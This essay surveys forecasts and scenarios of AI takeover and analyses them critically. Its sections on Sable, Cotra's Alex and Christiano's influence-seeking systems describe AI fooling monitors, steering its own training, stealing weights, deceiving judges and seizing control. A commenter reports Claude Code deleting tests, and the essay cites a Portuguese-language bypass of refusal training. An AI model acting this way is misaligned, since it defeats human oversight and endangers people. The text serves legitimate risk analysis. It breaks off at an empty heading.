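In December 2025 the group replaced both its timeline and takeoff forecasts with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which has to match a workforce with 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the best and 30 times as fast.

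The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of the five years came from a smaller speed-up before coding is fully automated. Faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so later gains take more work, but the old model assumed that AI that doubled researchers' productivity would permanently double the rate of progress. The old code also overestimated how much partial automation of coding would help, partly because of a bug. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from slower growth in chips and staff, counting the chips that experiments need, and new estimates of other inputs.

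The takeoff also became slower. The new model focuses on *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the feedback loop Lifland describes, making software ten times as efficient improves the AI's taste enough to multiply research output by 10ᴹ. The next tenfold gain requires 10ᵝ times as much accumulated research. If M is larger than β, each gain comes sooner than the last.

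In the model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, a quick takeoff needs something more, most likely additional chips. The money for those chips has to come from customers or investors, which gives them a larger part in self-improvement than they have in the original forecast.

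The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in skilled human working time, that the AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland now estimated that this was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder must handle, from three years of human work to one.

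In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. It also added two other ways of estimating them, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

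The August model also requires a company to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which slows the modelled takeoff somewhat. Lifland partly offset this by raising his estimate of how quickly research taste improves.

Lifland's interview appeared in the same month, though the dates he mentions match the group's forecasts from before the spring. He put his median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at two years, with a one-in-five chance that it would take ten or more. He thought slower takeoffs were plausible but less urgent, because people could deal with them later. Firms would have time to adopt a few more generations of AI in a two-year gap. If the gap lasted ten years, much of the economy could reorganise around AI before superintelligence, and the order in *AI 2027* would hold only in the sense that coding was automated first.

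### Criticisms of the modelling

The most serious objection is that the dates depend on a curve whose shape nobody can measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, suggested that someone else could choose a curve that fits the past equally well but becomes infinite in 2045. Lifland agreed that forecasters will have this problem until they find a trend they can agree on. In December 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that assuming steady doublings instead would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

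The August update partly answers this, because all three methods gave similar dates and two of them depend much less on that curve. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing beliefs, and that Lifland had seen results from a simple version before he set his inputs for the speed-up method.

Two other critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, found mistakes in the original timeline model, and Lifland changed it in response. He made the first corrections in May 2025, within weeks of publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. He rejected titotal's broader argument that forecasts of this kind have little value. The episode gives him some support, because the model spelled out its assumptions and critics could find the mistakes. But the confident-looking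 curves published in April 2025 did contain a multi-year error.

AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 turns against its makers, but no comparable model supports this. The takeover depends on that assumption, though the case for self-improvement before wide release does not. Lifland told AXRP that the typical view on the team when it started was that AI would be misaligned, and that he was confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

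### The 2025 and 2026 entries

The AI Futures Project, grading its own predictions in the spring of 2026, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In August it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. At 75%, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 cover about 15 months of the story, so events have reached roughly the story's summer of 2026.

The story's predictions about coding have been the most accurate. In the story, specialised coding agents become useful in 2025 while general assistants struggle, and early 2026 is labelled "Coding Automation". By February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. But the authors think they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the story, and reality is further behind on that measure.

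The entry for mid-2026 was less accurate. It has China's government merging the country's AI companies into one national effort and building a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. Its authors concede that they would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. AI 2027 was close on the gap between China and the United States, which it put at six months and its authors now measure at about seven. It also gave OpenBrain better defences against criminal hackers than Anthropic or OpenAI had by this point. Its largest error was about public attention, because the survey chosen to measure it showed no growing concern about AI.

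The coding tools of 2026 fit the story's dates better than its order, in which self-improvement inside one company comes before wide release. Anthropic both sells Claude Code and uses it internally, so its customers and researchers have been getting much the same help. It began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. This doesn't contradict the story yet, because OpenBrain also sells Agent-1 in early 2026. OpenBrain first starts holding a model back for many months in January 2027. If real progress runs at three-quarters of the story's pace, the equivalent moment would come in the middle of that year.

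## Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence from one new kind of system

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes from improving the kind of AI that companies already sell. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that this kind will ever become superintelligent. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that superintelligence will come from a different, not yet invented kind of AI that learns much as the human brain does. If he is right, today's language models could spread through the economy for years without becoming the systems that take over.

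Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets without being shown how. Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with vast amounts of computing power and engineering. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, so it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.

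Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. He thinks superintelligence would follow within two years, and possibly immediately, since a single training run might go all the way there. He also expects a human-level system to need only a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, or about 2 × 10²² operations. A commenter on the essay priced 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away.

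"Impressive" here means doing something that language models can't, which rules out a long deployment period for the new kind of AI. An early version will struggle to attract customers or attention while language models do the same work better. So the more useful language models become, the longer their successor stays obscure and the less time it has to earn money before it is superintelligent. Byrnes allows that an early version might find a profitable use, for instance in robotics. But he isn't sure that even its developers would put it to work before it became superintelligent, because they might still be testing it.

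Self-improvement hardly matters in this scenario. Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027* the difficulty rises steeply, but the effort rises faster because AI contributes to the research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once somebody has the right idea, so human researchers could reach superintelligence without AI's help. He thinks an AI good enough to take over AI research from humans would already be good at everything else.

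The spread of language models would still affect what happens next, because it would leave many chips in the world. Byrnes expects enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. A hostile AI could therefore do without people after very little preparation, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* first spends years building robot factories. He doesn't expect weaker AI systems to hinder it, even if they have been in use everywhere for five years, because a superintelligence could outbid or crush them. If training costs so little, tens of thousands of groups could do it, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly.

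### Unemployment before or after

In early 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked Byrnes whether nearly everyone would lose their jobs before or after this step. Byrnes said he expected "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss". In his view, the new kind of AI could do every human job, but by then people would have much bigger concerns than jobs. Quoting Yudkowsky, he compared the question to asking how trade between America and China would fare if the moon crashed into the Earth.

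Byrnes doesn't expect language models to take all the jobs first, because they can't keep building on what they learn. A mathematician can invent a concept, play with it for months and then invent another on top of it. A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change while it works. Anything new has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doubted that they would develop science and technology as people did. He thinks the same weakness affects humble work such as packing groceries, where people get a feel for what goes where after doing it long enough.

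When Shapira asked whether AI would take 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, Byrnes said he would bet against it but hadn't thought about it enough to have a firm opinion. He also declined to name a level of unemployment that language models could never cause. Shapira expects the opposite order, in which present-day AI puts huge numbers of people out of work and runaway self-improvement follows a couple of years later. Shapira suggested getting around the learning problem with a second process that takes notes on the AI's work and retrains it every few days. Byrnes replied that if anyone got open-ended learning to work in a language model, the model would become more ruthless and less friendly than today's.

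In the essay, Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, in the same class as search engines and programming tools, but by late 2026 they were doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. This makes it more likely that language models will help find the new kind of AI, if it exists, though it doesn't show that a language model can build on its own ideas for years.

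Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if they did, since the danger he worries about comes afterwards. But their help would affect the order of events, because AI would already be speeding up AI research inside companies, and Byrnes's sudden step would be one of the results.

### A weaker version on a bigger cluster

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the best case against Byrnes in the comments on the essay. He argued that before anyone has a complete version of the new kind of AI, someone will have a worse and very inefficient one. It might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, a company with a huge cluster of chips would train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Developers would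 also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

He used Go to estimate the distance. AlphaGo's successors gained perhaps two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, he estimated, going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement, which he put at 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 40,000 times as much computation.

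Byrnes answered that a partial version would be weaker and unimpressive. He said a system missing part of the brain's method does nothing that language models can't do, so nobody notices it until it is nearly finished. Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps, each of which must have been useful. A third pointed out that people copying a finished design may not follow those steps. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece can have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place.

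Byrnes also doubted that imitation would help the new kind of AI. He imagined a woman with a brain module that made her repeat whatever she had heard someone else say in the same situation, and thought the module would hinder her understanding. He responded to Greenblatt's central argument, which was about efficiency, mainly by asking what the improvements in language models had consisted of. Greenblatt replied that companies keep most of that secret.

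Byrnes preferred to compare language models with the older Go programs and the new kind of AI with AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own view, because the older programs played fairly well for years before AlphaGo overtook them, and AlphaGo needed a large company's computers. By analogy, language models would automate a good deal of human work before a new system, trained over a year or two at great expense, surpassed people.

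Greenblatt's argument about cost is more convincing than Byrnes's reply. Companies with enormous clusters have good reason to try a promising method while it is still inefficient. But this doesn't mean the new kind of AI would be used commercially for long, since Greenblatt expects it to automate AI research first. He expects the takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. If Greenblatt is right about cost, only a few companies could build such a system at first, and governments would know where to look for it.

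### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also imagine a single new system in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable has three advantages over earlier models. It has a lasting memory, it gets better the more chips it runs on at once, and it reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, gives the events in this order:

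1. Galvanic runs Sable on mathematics problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 chips. During the night Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's alarms no longer recognise thoughts of escape. It can't get out, so it solves the problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen its plans.
2. Days after that training, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.
3. The copies on customers' networks begin to work together. They steal Sable's weights from Galvanic and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips.
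4. Sable tries to improve itself but gives up for the time being, because further training might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand.
5. It secretly replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model, which Galvanic then releases to the public.
6. Over about five months it collects money and human helpers, gains access to laboratories and sabotages rival AI projects. It then arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer.
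7. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead. Firms are so short of workers that nobody resists automation any longer, and factories start to produce humanoid robots to replace the dead.
8. Three years after the overnight run, Sable finally understands its own workings. It improves itself repeatedly, becomes a superintelligence and goes on to destroy what is left of humanity.

Sable goes into commercial use shortly before it escapes. It first tries to improve itself after the escape, and fails. Its attack then leads to mass automation, and successful self-improvement comes last. This order is close to the reverse of what Yudkowsky described in 2021, when his AI improved itself inside the company and customers played no part. Sable escapes through its customers' networks, and the public's use of Sable-mini gives it an income and people to manipulate.

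Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to make the story slow and easy to follow, not as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible story from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. By delaying self-improvement, Yudkowsky and Soares could show that an AI might take over without it.

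The new abilities aren't essential to the plot either, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In AI in Context's video version, Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, much as a stronger version of today's models might. In the book, Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, overnight but held back to avoid attention.

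Galvanic's behaviour is harder to believe. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the carelessness of the company, and of humanity in general, is one of the weakest points in the story. If Galvanic had noticed Sable scheming, it could have connected fewer chips.

### One try or several

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, objects that this depends on a sudden leap in ability that their book barely mentions and never defends. Collier thinks the claim makes sense only if present systems are so unlike a superintelligence that people could learn nothing from studying them. She writes that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".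 She adds that AI has spent years between the abilities of a dull human and a brilliant one, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost immediately.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable doesn't become a superintelligence until people have already lost. In his view, Yudkowsky considers present work insufficient rather than irrelevant. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, with time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything engineers know about spacecraft would help, but everyone would die if the attempt failed. Harms agreed that a long period with weaker AI would probably improve people's skill. But failures with an AI that can't take over the world are practice at an easier task.

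In the discussion, Clara Collier withdrew her claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed some radical break. Sable forms a workable escape plan overnight, and all the safeguards that had contained earlier models fail at once. Other commenters defended the story, noting that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers, and that earlier models in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining. Collier replied that if Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, the lessons from them should be of some use in containing it.

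Her better argument was that whether an AI can take over depends on the world around it as well as on the AI. The biologists she had asked doubted that anyone could design a virus like Sable's without long rounds of real experiments. She therefore expected a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone, and thought that much would depend on how people responded. Another commenter went further and expected successive waves of AI, each taking over a little more of the world's business, with people able to make corrections along the way and no single system ever being decisive. That future would still carry the risk of a gradual loss of control.

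Collier shows that the book doesn't prove its title. She said she would have agreed with a claim that the risk was unacceptably high. She doesn't show that practice on weak systems removes the final test, because people who have corrected a hundred of them may still build a system they can't correct.

### MacAskill and the general's army

In his criticism of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people would get several tries at making AI safe. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use AI slightly below human level to help make the next system safe, then use both to help with the one after that, and so on. They would also get a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems would be like.

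Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers to win. Tests of his loyalty before that day are weak evidence of what he will do afterward, because disloyalty was not yet worthwhile when he was tested. If the ruler somehow trains the general, while he is weak, to stop thinking about coups, the training still has to hold once he is strong. Bensinger compared slow progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

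He also doubted that AI assistants would solve the problem, because he expected them to be as stumped as people, confidently wrong, or unwilling to help. Byrnes has a further reason for doubt. He thinks that by the time the new kind of AI he expects can contribute to safety research, it will find inventing superintelligence much easier than making it safe.

MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread his position. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10% and favours a wide range of measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all work before superintelligence would be insufficient, even with help from near-human AI and extra time gained by restraining it or making deals with it. Bensinger accepted that he might have misunderstood and said he would link to any clarification.

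The example of the general supports Bostrom's warning about good track records, but it doesn't show that the ruler must lose. The ruler could station other troops nearby, or stage a false opportunity and see what the general does. Both are easier with years to prepare. MacAskill's plan, however, needs every generation of AI to be safe enough to help with the next, so one undetected failure could spoil all the later steps.

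### Who fixes the problems, and which lessons last

How long people live with weaker AI also affects who does the safety work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people already worried about catastrophe will do most of the relevant research. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems appear first in commercial products, and companies assign many engineers to them. Specialists should then look for the problems those engineers will miss, which Shlegeris described as collaborating across time with a much larger group of people who may not be careful enough.

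One critic replied that companies fix the problems their customers can see. A company will change an algorithm that chases clicks if users dislike it, but has no reason to act on subtle harm that nobody traces back to the algorithm. Training a system to please people may only teach it to hide its faults. Shlegeris expected people to notice slight misbehaviour in systems they used every day, and thought small disasters would teach them more. Both can be right about different faults. A long deployment period would probably make AI much better at not annoying its users, but would do less to stop an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

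Some fixes also work in one situation but not in another. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that companies trained language models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. A programmer commenting on Harms's essay complained that Claude Code still sometimes deleted the tests its code was supposed to pass, though less often than before. These systems were too weak to do great harm, so engineers could try again, but the failures suggest that a safeguard that has worked only under familiar conditions may fail under new ones.

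Lessons from weak systems are most likely to carry over to strong ones if both are the same kind of system and engineers understand why a fix works. Testing weak systems in staged situations where misbehaviour seems likely to succeed would also help. If the AI can't tell that the opportunity is false, its behaviour is better evidence of what it would do with a real one than years of good service are. The test loses much of its value once an AI can recognise it.

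Such tests would work poorly on Byrnes's new kind of AI, because it would keep learning after they ended. It might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later. If he is right that it would go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, engineers would also have very few weak versions to learn from, no matter how long firms had been using language models.

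## Takeover through economic deployment, without a self-improvement phase

People could also lose control to AI that never improves itself. In several scenarios, firms and governments give AI more and more work because it does the work well, until they can no longer take that work back. Deployment itself then leads to takeover, and some of these scenarios don't require power-seeking AI.

### Christiano's two failures

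Christiano described two such failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, a machine-learning system can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly check the result.

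Institutions give AI measurable goals that stand in for what people want, such as profit in place of value to customers, or the number of reported crimes in place of safety. These measures work for a while, and people correct them when they fail. But as AI gets better at improving the numbers, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to devise, so AI devises them too, and people again judge its work by something measurable.

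Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time. Populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to change, and any country that held AI back would fall behind economically and militarily.

The other failure involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favors systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well because doing so gets it deployed. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they reward the appearance of honesty. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

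While people can still recover from failures, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful, because people would shut down one that misbehaved alone. Once society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, all the influence-seeking systems have a reason to stop cooperating, and they don't need a secret agreement to do so at the same time. Christiano expected the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. People could also lose control without violence, for instance if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

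This scenario requires AI throughout business, government, policing and the armed forces, and can happen without self-improvement. Faster progress makes the problems worse, but if it is fast enough, broad deployment never happens and the same problems arise inside an AI company instead. Christiano gave no timetable but said he would be scared even if people had several years. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the point of no return as having delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, so that almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to go back.

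Christiano expected smaller failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would learn something from these failures, but if they handled them well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that frightened them into relying less on AI. A long deployment period would therefore give people warnings but also make it harder to act on them.

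### Cotra's automated scientists

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a mixed case. A fictional company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematical puzzles to business advice, with people judging much of the work. Finally, Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on chips, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and machine learning itself.

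Cotra argued that AI takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions:

- AI companies keep training more powerful models and don't pause before one of them could defeat all of humanity.
- This kind of training, with larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce AI that can advance science and technology on its own.
- The companies work hard to make AI behave well from day to day but take only the most basic steps against a takeover.

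She thought the second assumption was plausible. She made the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, and didn't claim they were true.

Alex understands its own training very well. Cotra compares it to a young lawyer who knows that how much he drinks with colleagues after work will affect whether he becomes a partner. The people who judge Alex make systematic mistakes, so it earns more reward by sometimes deceiving them than by always being honest. This deception does little harm in the laboratory. Once deployed, copies of Alex change technology so quickly that people can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Taking permanent control then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards or achieve almost any other goal. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex mostly learns to be more patient.

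Cotra's scenario requires AI to be deployed in research, but not in ordinary shops and offices. The economy is growing at about its usual rate when copies of Alex, the AI in the scenario, start work. They fit decades of innovation into months, and the world becomes radically unfamiliar within a few years. Because the copies also work on machine learning, self-improvement starts at almost the same time as deployment. This would speed up the takeover, but Cotra's argument doesn't depend on it. Alex is already capable enough when training ends, and its work on robots and biotechnology would give it the means to take over.

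Cotra thought AI would more likely improve more slowly than in this story, with different models specialising and learning through years of commercial use. She simplified the story because she thought most of its argument would carry over to this slower path. The argument about the sudden change in Alex's situation is the least certain to carry over, because deploying specialised models one after another would give people more chances to notice deception.

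### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a catastrophe with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The catastrophe begins when competing companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

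Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and with robotic manufacturers, forming a "production web" that can run without any outside firm. Within a few years, most have replaced all their human workers and given them generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Even company directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people's interests or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which its machines don't need.

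Critch compares competition between firms in this process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it makes no difference who is in front. In another version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind, but the result is the same. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would therefore not be enough to prevent that result.

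The production web needs AI throughout one complete supply chain, from mines and power stations to factories, but not in every industry. Self-improvement is a minor detail in the slow versions, where one firm's engineering software upgrades the management software. It matters more in a fast version, in which automated trading organisations start their own AI research within about three months. These organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150. Early in the second year, they start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

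Christiano doubted that this could happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. A fully automated firm could compete as hard as any other and still pass its profits on to shareholders. If oxygen were running out, an AI working for people would try to secure some for them. He suspected that Critch's story relied on AI that was misaligned in the ordinary way.

Critch replied that a company's directors would at first meet their automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. But the meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would tell the chief executive to carry on without meetings, even after it warned that its decisions would suit them less. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times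 is almost zero.

That calculation assumes that the small errors all add up and nobody corrects any of them. Critch's reply explains how directors might lose touch with their companies, but not why they wouldn't resume the meetings when food ran short. His story is much more convincing if the AI is unreliable from the start, because competition would then give firms a strong reason to use it anyway.

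One commenter noted that slower progress makes failures among many competing systems less dangerous, but reduces the danger less than it does for takeover by a single system. If so, those failures would make up a larger share of the remaining risk after a long deployment period.

### When the economy, the state and culture can do without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of takeover by deployment. It argues that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't function without human work, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

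In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, firms have less reason to produce what people want. Firms replace people to stay competitive, and also because workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI may soon make worthless.

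Wages may be a poor warning sign. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over tasks and then collapse before AI can do all of them.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and the economy then grows by 30% a year while their income grows by 3%. After ten years they are about a third richer, but their share of income has fallen to about a tenth. This is relative disempowerment, because they live better than before but have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. Absolute disempowerment is when people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

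States have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of why governments built schools and extended the vote. Even dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and both countries later became democracies. States that are funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that got its taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing orders, and it might be able to stop protests before they began. Elections could continue while AI advised the politicians, drafted the laws and carried them out.

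Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI that writes, recommends and even consumes culture would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

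Kulveit and colleagues think the natural defence, using one of these three spheres to protect people in the others, may only move the problem from one sphere to another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what voters see and believe. Giving voters more power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

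Of all these scenarios, this one requires the widest deployment, because AI has to be a better alternative to people in almost every role. It doesn't require a leap in ability or any AI that seeks power. A self-improvement phase would make the change happen sooner and give people less time to adapt, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates of their own, but they quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after.

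Oil states are reasonable evidence that governments neglect citizens they don't need. But those states still have human rulers, who have often done very well. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that most people could lose their influence than the claim that everyone would.

### Owners and voters

Davidson made this objection in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI can invest for them. All income goes to human owners if AI systems aren't paid, and governments can tax the systems if they are. He accepted that economic power would probably end up with very few people, but argued that it would stay with humans. He also couldn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had lost everything, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson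 guessed that all humans losing power to AI that does what it is told was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that share ownership and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them, and the state would have less and less reason to do so. He also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. In the same way, AI working for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. A commenter pointed out that one British king was executed and another deposed, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of power. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

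Another exchange concerned whether keeping people in control is a competitive disadvantage. A defender of the argument imagined two teams of people and AI. One tells its AI to become as powerful as possible, and the other adds that its people must stay in charge. He expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. A critic answered that the second team's AI could pursue power in the same way and let people decide later how to use it. The critic added that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world output, so keeping people alive would be a small handicap. Someone else objected that maintaining today's living standards costs far more than food.

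The critics have the better argument if AI reliably does what its owners ask, because competition alone doesn't explain why every owner would end up with nothing. But people who own almost nothing have little reason to be reassured by this, and a small group of humans controlling obedient AI is a serious danger even though it isn't an AI takeover.

Competition might also make AI more reliable, since customers prefer products that do what they ask. Cotra agrees that companies have to fix everyday faults, such as deleting a customer's code, before they can sell an AI widely. But customers can only reward reliability they can check. An AI could be excellent at accounting and programming while giving slightly self-serving advice about politics or the distant future, and few buyers would notice.

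Davidson used that weakness to build the strongest case he could for gradual disempowerment. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned. Using it brings a competitive advantage, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that they have no right to judge an AI that wants to spend resources on making paperclips. Those who disagree use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. He still doubted that the situation could last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years, and would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

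### Resistance and measurement

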